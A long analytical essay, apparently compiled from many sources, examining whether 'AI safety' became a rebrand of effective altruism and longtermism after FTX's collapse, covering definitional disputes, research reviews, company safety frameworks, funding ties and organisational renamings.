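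The fifth step is the weakest because it does not account for the benefits of specialisation. A cancer institute that does nothing about heart disease may still save more lives than it would by studying everything, as long as someone else studies heart disease. The problem arises when a health minister treats the institute as speaking for all of medicine. The step therefore mostly supports a point about who should advise governments, which is also what the ethics scholars care about most.

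The broad definition would not end the dispute over priorities either. A longtermist can agree to rank projects by the harm they prevent, count trillions of future people among the potential victims, and give nearly all the money to preventing extinction. Research on bias would then count as safety work but receive little of the funding.

Some AI ethics scholars might not want to speak for "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about legitimate power, or about justice for people an AI system has already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm, so they fall partly outside safety even on the broad conception. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a case for "absorbing race research into safety on safety's existing terms".

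### The reply from technical research

Many technical researchers reject the premise that their field is mainly about catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested that premise with a systematic review in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them.

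Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when a classifier that works well on clean data fails on blurred images, or when it learns from wrongly labelled examples. Others dealt with robots that must not break things while they learn, or with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a system. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

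Their method favoured this conclusion to some extent, because they left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where people worried about existential risk do much of their writing. Ahmed and colleagues studied the web forums and career-advice services, and found a community organised around catastrophe. The two results are compatible. Research on making AI systems safe is varied, and a smaller, better organised community within it has become its public face.

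The review only partly answers the ethics scholars. It refutes the claim that nobody in AI safety studies ordinary failures. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also complain that public discussion has narrowed to existential risk. They fear that this will drive away researchers with other motives, mislead the public and turn people who doubt the forecasts against safety measures in general. Their complaint is close to the ethics scholars' own, although they want to keep the word "safety".

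### Company frameworks and conference papers

The narrow meaning of "safety" has more practical effect when companies write it into their rules. Developers of the most capable models publish policies, usually called Frontier Safety Frameworks or Responsible Scaling Policies, that are based on conditional commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards.

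Silva and Oduro, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that the frameworks converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI systems. Most have no comparable rule for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model could disadvantage black applicants in housing or employment without crossing any threshold. The two exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

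*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a slightly different list of the three risks that the main companies track: cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research itself. It has no category for discrimination either. The paper also notes that new laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly require such frameworks, so what companies choose to call a safety threshold could influence what regulators look for. The frameworks show which harms count as "safety" when the label has consequences, but a gap in them doesn't prove neglect, because a company may still test for bias under another policy and remains subject to discrimination law.

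Silva and Oduro then looked for the same pattern in research. They had a language model classify 69,290 abstracts from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, using the narrow definition of safety they attribute to the company frameworks. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), slightly more than the 1,213 on ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content" did not count. Of all 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named black communities.

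They interpret this through the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argued that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. On their reading, harm that would reach him counts as a catastrophe, while harm to black people counts as bias, however severe.

Safety papers describe models and hardly mention people, but that doesn't quite explain why none names black communities. Among ethics papers that mention harm to people, roughly one in 43 does. At that rate, about six of the 246 safety papers that mention harm would too. Some of the gap arises because Silva and Oduro, as they acknowledge, assigned most papers on social bias to ethics by definition. Their better evidence is a measure that ignores those categories. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. The rest included studies in which filters meant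 to remove toxic language, a typical safety measure, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

One of their results is awkward for the ethics scholars. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about scheming AI systems, dangerous capabilities, methods of control or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters dealt with the inner workings of models, attempts to make them misbehave, and training them to behave. Some of these researchers surely have catastrophe in mind, and the study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where more of the work on extreme risks may appear. Still, to say that the field chiefly studies catastrophic harm describes its conference papers poorly. They are mainly about language models, and a reader often can't tell from the abstract what harm the author hopes to prevent.

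The classifier sorted papers by subject, not by the name their authors used, so the steep growth after 2023 can't show that researchers moved to "safety" once FTX had discredited their older terms. Silva and Oduro also found that the growth was in work on chat models, which suggests that ChatGPT had more to do with it than the bankruptcy did.

### Terms borrowed from safety engineering

The AI ethics scholars object that AI safety researchers use the word "safety" too narrowly. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that these researchers have removed the word's technical content. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and they judge AI safety by the standards of engineers who certify nuclear plants and weapons. Their term for replacing established meanings with vaguer ones is "safety revisionism".

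In safety engineering, people first decide how much risk is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later formalised risk analysis for nuclear power, thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and the public should decide, through its institutions, how much to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then design systems to meet a numerical limit. Under one common scale, a protective system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

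A "safety case" comes after that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the acceptable level of risk. They also find AI developers promising that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. A developer who works this way decides how much danger the public should tolerate and then whether its own product meets that standard.

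They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for trying to get a model to produce harmful output. An official responsible for a military system might hear the term, assume it refers to the tests used in computer security, and approve something that no safety engineer would.

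This comes closer to a charge of deception than anything in Gebru's essay, but the official is wrong about how reliable a machine is, not about what its makers believe about the far future. Khlaaf and West also suggest that the motive is to gain the trust engineers have earned and to speed up sales to the military. They allow that people may have weakened the standards "purposely or inadvertently", and they don't connect the change with FTX.

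*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is more sympathetic but supports part of their case, describing the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and poorly justified. It proposes making those thresholds consistent, while Khlaaf and West want public bodies to set them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to using engineering to decide what counts as safety, because traditional safety engineering has no precedent for harm from a system that pursues its own goals.

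### An old word, and what an audience hears

The fear of catastrophe from thinking machines is much older than EA. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. The phrase "AI safety" is more recent, but it was common well before 2022. In 2016, Dario Amodei and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda on accidents from poorly designed systems in the real world. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that people have used the phrase to refer to catastrophic risks from the start, and cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an early example.

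This literature therefore doesn't support the wording claim about "safety". Longtermists may have used the word more often after November 2022, but they were already using it before then. The literature doesn't support the motive claim either, because the suggested motives (influence over research, credibility with governments, military sales) would exist without a scandal. Ahmed and colleagues partly support the claim of continuity in ideas and funding.

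Concealment is harder to judge, because a word with a broad ordinary meaning and a narrow professional one can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a city council asks an "AI safety" institute to review software that flags benefit fraud, and the institute sends an expert on biological weapons. The council has misunderstood the name, but the institute may have described its work accurately on its website.

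Many people in the field have been open about the narrow meaning of "AI safety". On 1 September 2022, two months before the bankruptcy, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman published a guide to AI safety for newcomers. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, he used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably and admitted that the first phrase was vague enough to have other meanings. Hinton was similarly open in 2023, when he told *Rolling Stone* that he considered superhuman machines a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote this remark against him, and many people found the ranking offensive.

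Harding and Kirk-Giannini's distinction between the manifest and the operative concept is the nearest thing to evidence of concealment. But they describe a gap between what researchers say and what they do, not between what they tell outsiders and what they tell colleagues. Researchers who have never noticed this gap in themselves are not deceiving anyone.

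## Journalists and political opponents: undisclosed ties

The ethics scholars asked what the word "safety" covers. Journalists, and later the Trump administration and its allies, have instead complained that some organisations present themselves as AI safety groups without disclosing that they share funders and staff with effective altruism (EA). Grant records can show that a tie exists. A reporter who wants to show that the group hid it also has to find out what the group told its audience, and showing that the money changed anyone's advice takes still more evidence. The complaint doesn't depend on a rebrand, since an institute that opened in 2023 and never used the word "longtermism" can still keep quiet about its donor.

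### Campus clubs and congressional fellows

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on AI safety clubs at elite universities, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of people to work against rogue AI. Undergraduates who led clubs could receive $80,000 a year from its fellowship, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for their groups. Clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half.

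The article's best evidence of non-disclosure is an email. Gabriel Mukobi, who had come to AI safety through Stanford's EA club, wrote to student mailing lists in September 2022 to advertise a seminar on the subject. He did not mention EA or longtermism, and he had already blogged about guarding against "reputational hazards". But he did tell the students that failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", so they would have known what he feared, though not which movement had introduced him to the idea. He sent the email about two months before FTX failed, so he can't have been avoiding that scandal. His club did react to a different scandal. It stopped giving away Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* after an old message surfaced in January 2023 in which Bostrom had called black people less intelligent than white people.

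That October, Politico published an article on Washington, the first in what *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a LessWrong post, describes as a series on the influence of EA and AI safety groups. Lazzaro (2023) recounted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements.

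Lazzaro called this influence "covert", which is only partly fair. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, a profile of Horizon in its second year, named Open Philanthropy as its initial funder, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later put the seed money at $2.9 million. Readers could therefore find the donor, but a citizen who came to a senator's office to talk about AI may not have known who paid the person taking notes. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, far more than a dozen salaries would cost, but companies have to register their lobbyists and report what they spend.

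The placements did happen, and critics inferred from them that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind the companies now. Lazzaro cites no provision that a fellow wrote or removed. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an EA Forum post sharing the story, includes a joke about EA's "shadowy tendrils", but a commenter thought that the funders' strategy of working inside AI companies deserved discussion. Neither the campus story nor Lazzaro's account of the Washington story alleges a change of name.

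### "Effective obfuscation" and the bait-and-switch

Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, is sometimes quoted in support of the rebrand charge. Her Citation Needed essay *Effective obfuscation*, published in late 2023 after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, ends with a plea to try something new in technology and "not just give new names to the old". She meant that "effective altruism" and "effective accelerationism", the rival creed that AI should advance as fast as possible, were new names for Silicon Valley's utopianism and greed. Her essay, like Torres's series on eugenics, treats EA as the new label, not "AI safety".

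White's evidence consists of examples, including Bankman-Fried and the £15 million that prominent effective altruists spent on an Oxford manor for conferences. These show that some rich people found the philosophy convenient, but they can't establish that most members adopted it for that reason, and White conceded that some members give away much of their income and live modestly. She also observed that "effective altruists" had become one synonym for AI safety advocates, but added in a footnote that the vast majority of people who care about the responsible development of AI are not effective altruists. Later critics often left out that qualification.

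Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes a more serious accusation and has better evidence. Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote it after Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024. She argues that the movement advertised global poverty relief while its core members cared mainly about AI. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman to distinguish a "public-facing" EA from a "core" EA, and supports the distinction with forum posts from 2011 to 2020.

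Some of these posts are damning because they show the same people stating a belief to insiders and recommending that it be played down to outsiders, which is what the concealment claim needs. The reporters in Washington found nothing as direct. In 2011 a user whom Weiss-Blatt identifies as a leader in the movement wrote that the careers charity that became 80,000 Hours should talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk could not be the public face of EA, and that only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that people like him "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

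Weiss-Blatt then infers that EA's founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits, but the posts don't establish that. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often find them convincing. This could reflect a plan to mislead them or people changing their minds. The movement's 2017 survey found the same shift but doesn't settle which explanation is right. A 2019 guide for members warned that mentioning only the popular causes "might be misleading" and advised them to name a wide range.

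If the charitable giving was bait, it was also very expensive. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, notes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, an EA charity evaluator. GiveWell estimates that the money will save more than 340,000 lives.

The dates also make these posts hard to use in the FTX charge. Weiss-Blatt herself records that in 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority and 80,000 Hours called AI the world's most pressing problem, so the supposedly secret cause was public six years before the collapse. In 2015, AI risk was the part that might put people off, and charity for the poor made it respectable, but according to the FTX charge, EA's own name is now the embarrassment and AI safety is the respectable part. A critic could reconcile the two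 by saying that the movement always leads with whatever outsiders will accept, but posts that end in 2020 can't show why anyone chose a word in 2023.

### SB 1047 and the borrowed arguments

In 2024 opponents of a California bill came closer to alleging a change of wording. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. According to the newsletter From the New World, the bill's supporters started with "sci-fi logic" about human extinction and ended with arguments already familiar to politicians, about terrorism, social media and party politics. When legislators grew sceptical, the newsletter says, supporters began to present a bill about slowing down AI research as one about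 bioterrorism.

The grants and the co-sponsorship are on record. The claim that CAIS drafted the bill "in all but name" comes from an opponent's article in Pirate Wires. The alleged switch of arguments has the least support, because the newsletter's author doesn't compare the supporters' early speeches with their late ones, or the first draft of the bill with the last. A supporter who had always feared both rogue AI and engineered pandemics would naturally say more about pandemics to legislators who worry about terrorism. The author partly accepts this explanation, comparing the supporters to a politician who courts the party base in a primary and everyone else in the general election, which would mean they changed their arguments to win votes. The author names Bankman-Fried as a backer of the movement but does not suggest that anyone changed the argument because of him.

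One piece of testimony about concealment comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, which wrote that many people at other groups agree with it, but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". MIRI shares the fear of extinction, so the claim comes from an ally rather than an opponent. But MIRI also prides itself on bluntness, and the quoted passage names nobody. By MIRI's account, these people water down how dangerous they think AI is, not their connection with EA. CAIS would be a poor example of this, since in 2023 it published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

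The newsletter's author then defines AI safety as a fusion of EA with "pre-existing political interests to control AI". That definition excludes the hundreds of papers on noisy data and careful robots that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected. It also makes the tie to EA true by definition, when the tie is supposed to be a discovery.

### Weiss-Blatt's map and Sacks's "complex"

By 2025, people in power were making the accusation. In September, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* profiled Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. In a 2017 speech, Matheny had told an EA audience that there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions that we should be picking as effective altruists". An unnamed former defence official told Fox that Matheny had since set out to "infiltrate" think tanks and agencies with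 people who shared his fears. RAND replied that Matheny wants a range of views and encourages talented young people to enter public service. The speech shows that he wanted effective altruists in government, but he said so openly, which counts against the charge of infiltration.

The following month David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Regulatory capture means that a company gets the state to write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks and his colleagues came from wealthy technology interests themselves and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it professed to fear.

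In November Sacks widened the target to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced his case to Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strictly regulating or halting AI. By her count, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and other EA donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source. She concluded that the movement was "top down", not grassroots.

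Sacks went further and claimed that the money had manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides EA grants, including their labour markets and how freely people can criticise technology policy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made a better objection to Roytburg. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and not about extinction, which is the fear that donors were accused of spending a billion dollars to spread.

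Weiss-Blatt's map is better evidence of funding than of a conspiracy. It places university laboratories alongside campaign groups and blogs, and these may use the same terms without coordinating. Open Philanthropy did not deny funding such work, and told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants to realise the benefits. Neither Weiss-Blatt's map nor Sacks's use of it depends on a rebrand having happened.

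### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post claiming that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Right-wing commentators suspected a campaign and began tracing funding. DataRepublican, a pseudonymous writer who analyses non-profit networks, said that one label "kept popping up" among people calling for a slowdown, and announced a map of the effective altruism (EA) network.

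She also argued that the label mattered because effective altruists multiply any non-zero chance of extinction by an infinite loss. She said they therefore need no evidence of how AI would kill anyone, and will accept coercion, world government or Chinese dominance to reduce the chance. Torres reconstructed their reasoning in a similar way, but to support the opposite politics, and Brennan's reply about forecasts applies here too. A map of grants can't show which of these arguments a grantee accepts.

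According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), the New York Post then ran a story connecting Amodei and others to EA. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting, a post Singer at first took for satire. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) relayed an Axios report about a memo, circulating in the White House, that attacked EA as alarmist, globalist and sect-like. According to Khaleej Times, the memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". That line presumably refers to work such as Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different animals' welfare matters. DataRepublican read those estimates as making 32 shrimp equal to one human, though she acknowledged that the researchers disclaim any absolute ratio.

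These attacks are on effective altruists' beliefs, and they use the movement's old name. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, also attacked beliefs when he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In a post quoted by ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he wrote that both have an enlightened few who claim special knowledge of the future and restrain everyone else for their own good.

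The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes the plainest charge of concealment from the right. It accuses safety advocates of having "presented themselves as mere neutral experts" while they pursued political control of AI. Its evidence is their proposals, such as outside monitors and international coordination, and that Amodei agreed with Coxon instead of condemning him. But two people at one company publicly saying the same thing is weak evidence of a hidden plan. Coxon's language also doesn't fit the theory that "safety" is a soft word for extinction, since he wrote openly about extinction in a post that drew more than 100 million views.

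Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* has a better example of non-disclosure. Irreplaceable, a group that launched on 28 August to organise student walkouts against AI, offered its organisers $2,000 a week and named no donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for CAIS. The day before the launch, the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators told the EA community that Irreplaceable had originated at CAIS. Students would not have learned this from the group's website. But Protos only inferred that EA donors were funding the campaign and that it would serve an EA agenda, and the group's staff included veterans of climate campaigns who had their own aims.

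The New Republic covered the same quarrel from the left. It reported that EA faded after FTX, then returned under its own name when the Defense Department attacked it. The article presents the philosophy as moral cover for the very rich and cites Bankman-Fried's admission that his talk of ethics had been partly a front, but adds that this is "in no way true of everyone" who takes an interest in EA. It also says that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk have funded parts of the movement, so some of EA's former patrons are now closer to the administration that attacks it.

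### Serving the industry or strangling it

Critics on the left mostly say that "safety" helps AI companies, because talk of extinction distracts legislators from rules about bias, labour and copyright. Critics on the right mostly say that it will stifle the companies and give China the lead. Some of these critics agree more than they appear to, so their complaints don't simply cancel out or show that safety advocates are right. Sacks and The Dossier both argue that heavy rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors, and a left-wing opponent of monopoly could agree.

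The disagreement is a reason not to infer a group's policies from its donor. In 2023, Politico's sources expected Open Philanthropy's money to help AI companies avoid binding rules. A year later, a group that had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy co-sponsored a binding rule that much of the industry fought. Sacks's allies expect the same money to stop AI development, yet Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Someone who knows only that Moskovitz funded a think tank can't tell whether it will ask Congress for a licence requirement, a research subsidy or a pause.

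### Anthropic's leaders and the word "outdated"

Anthropic is the best case for the charge of undisclosed ties, because its leaders have spoken on the record about effective altruism (EA) and others have checked their statements. When WIRED asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, about the movement for a feature in early 2025, she said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

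An EA Forum member writing as burner2 (2025) replied in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* that the connection was large and obvious. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, then led Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Askell was once married to MacAskill. Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, was the 43rd person to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, an EA charity. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and had shared a house with Karnofsky. Other members evidently thought the complaint had some merit, since they voted the post up to a score of 319.

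Some of these statements are easier to dispute than others. Only Daniela Amodei knows whether she identifies with EA, and nothing in burner2's list contradicts her. "Not the expert" is misleadingly modest, since she is married to one of the movement's best-known figures. It is also doubtful that EA was "outdated", because the movement still had conferences, charities and a busy forum. If she meant that people around her had stopped using the term, her remark is evidence for the wording claim. But she didn't say why they had stopped, so the quotation can't show that FTX was the reason.

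WIRED printed the facts about Karnofsky directly after her answer, so its readers could judge for themselves. The omission would matter more if nobody supplied those facts. For example, a legislator who hears Anthropic recommend a rule, and then hears a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy endorse it, may count two independent opinions. The legislator would want to know that Anthropic's president is married to Open Philanthropy's former head. That is an ordinary conflict of interest whatever any of them thinks about future generations, and they can disclose it without declaring their beliefs.

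Dario Amodei has since gone further and says he is not part of EA, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026). His early ties don't refute him, since people leave movements, as Torres did. Giving What We Can began by asking people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty, and GiveWell evaluates charities that mostly work on the same problem. The best-documented links therefore show that he once cared about giving effectively to the poor, but not that he fears AI because of EA or that he is still a member many years later.

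People may also decline the label without renouncing the ideas. In *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant compared the position to that of a liberal Episcopalian among people who have only ever met Mormons. Saying "I'm a Christian" would be true but would give them entirely the wrong picture. The title attributes the reluctance to FTX, which fits the motive claim, but the participant's explanation would apply to any movement that outsiders know by a single faction. It is a better excuse for saying "I'm not really an EA" than for saying that one hardly knows what EA is.

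A shared funder is even weaker evidence of shared views than an old friendship. Open Philanthropy gave Paul Edwards and Steve Luby of Stanford more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI. Asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he told the Washington Post, "Not happening." A network map would nonetheless link him to Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars will mostly choose people who share its concerns, so the tie is some evidence about its grantees as a group, but poor evidence about any one of them.

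### The reply from the Centre for Effective Altruism

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered the campaign in November 2026 in the AFP interview that Khaleej Times carried. He treated the attention as a chance to explain the movement rather than a reason to hide. He said EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". His main point was that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and he cited the movement's larger spending on global health to support it.

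That is a fair answer to the Daily Caller, a conservative outlet that had dubbed the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel", but it doesn't answer the journalists who started with Horizon and the campus clubs. They asked how much AI safety depends on EA, while Robinson described AI safety's share of EA. A movement may give most of its money to malaria nets and still fund most of the organisations in a much smaller field. Robinson also couldn't have disclosed those organisations' ties for them, because his charity supports the movement but doesn't direct it.

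## Did the wording change because of FTX, and was the reason hidden?

Unlike the complaint about undisclosed donors, the rebrand charge needs people who changed their vocabulary after FTX failed. The clearest cases are organisations that renamed a team, a fund or a programme, because a new name has a date and sometimes a published explanation. (A person who declines a label, as Anthropic's leaders have done with "effective altruism", may never have liked it.)

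### The names that changed

On 27 November 2023, a year after the bankruptcy, the effective altruist Tom Barnes posted a list of recent renamings on the EA Forum. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) reported that over about six months EA organisations had begun to justify their work less by longtermism and more by "global catastrophic risks", meaning disasters that could endanger billions of people. One of his examples was the Open Philanthropy team that recruits and supports people to work on such risks, whose former name still appears in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. In late 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme, for reasons set out in its *AI Program Update* (2025), and then renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

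| When | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| By November 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), a team at Open Philanthropy | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | None on the team's page |
| By November 2023 | "Creating a better future", a cause area at Giving What We Can | "Reducing global catastrophic risks" | To include donors with different reasons for giving, according to a reply to Barnes |
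| November 2023 | Longtermism Fund, which Longview Philanthropy manages | Emerging Challenges Fund | No separate reason for the name |
| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, a programme at Open Philanthropy | Navigating Transformative AI | To cover AI's benefits too, and to correct the belief that Open Philanthropy opposes AI |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | People confused it with OpenAI and the Open Society Foundations |

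Only two of the five old names contained the word "longtermism", and both disappeared in 2023. Giving What We Can replaced an inoffensive label, "creating a better future", with one that names the danger, an odd choice if the aim was to sound less alarming. Open Philanthropy did drop "risks" from the name of its AI programme, but that was nearly three years after FTX failed, and the old name contained no EA jargon. The funder's own former name contained none either. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it told the EA Forum that its relationship with the movement had not changed.

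Two renamings are a small sample, and Barnes was looking for changes. One person who replied to him doubted that there was a general shift, since the Long-Term Future Fund, an older EA fund, was still running. Some people also kept using "longtermist" after it became embarrassing. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky used it in a headline on 30 January 2023, eleven weeks after the bankruptcy, when *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced that grants were resuming. Some teams and funds did therefore drop "longtermism" as a label, but closer to the middle of 2023 than to November 2022.

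### Extinction after FTX

People kept talking about extinction after FTX collapsed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is open about the fear of extinction, but the institute prides itself on bluntness, so the book is a poor guide to how more cautious organisations talk. The 2023 statement is better evidence, because its signatories included company heads with products to sell and scientists who had never been longtermists.

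Open Philanthropy described the risks of AI differently to different readers. Its general announcement about the AI programme said that many experts thought AI could "endanger human civilization". On the same day, Open Philanthropy told readers of LessWrong, many of whom worry about AI, that it still considered human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible". The LessWrong wording is stronger, but the site is public, and the general announcement also warned of serious danger.

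So people worried about AI still spoke of the end of humanity, not only of lesser catastrophes. "Extinction" is if anything blunter than "existential risk", which also covers futures in which humanity survives but achieves little. The philosophical argument that used to accompany the fear, about the moral weight of people in the distant future, became less common. A critic can reply that people played down the philosophy because it was embarrassing. The best evidence about that motive comes from before FTX failed.

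### The same advice, before the collapse

On 11 February 2022, nine months before the bankruptcy, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda urged effective altruists to take the moral philosophy out of their introductory talks. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (Nanda 2022), he argued that the chance of an existential catastrophe in his lifetime was at least 1 percent from AI and at least 0.1 percent from biological threats. He thought anyone who accepted those numbers already had enough reason to act, so the usual discussion of future generations was "an unnecessary distraction". Nanda had recently started working for Anthropic, but said the opinion was his own.

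Scott Alexander made a similar case that April in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022). He observed that "long-termism" was taking up more and more of EA's branding, and gave the FTX Future Fund as one example. He thought the word was a bad way to start a conversation, though he had nothing against the fund. He cited a forecast of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052, and argued that if such a system might kill the listener and everyone she knows, there is no need to ask her first whether she cares about people in the year 30,000.

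Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would nearly always support the same projects, and he had to invent a case in which they would disagree. In it, you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist also counts all the people who would never be born, and so chooses the chance to prevent the war. But nobody can promise to end poverty for a billion people, and Alexander admitted that he had included that certainty to make the calculation work.

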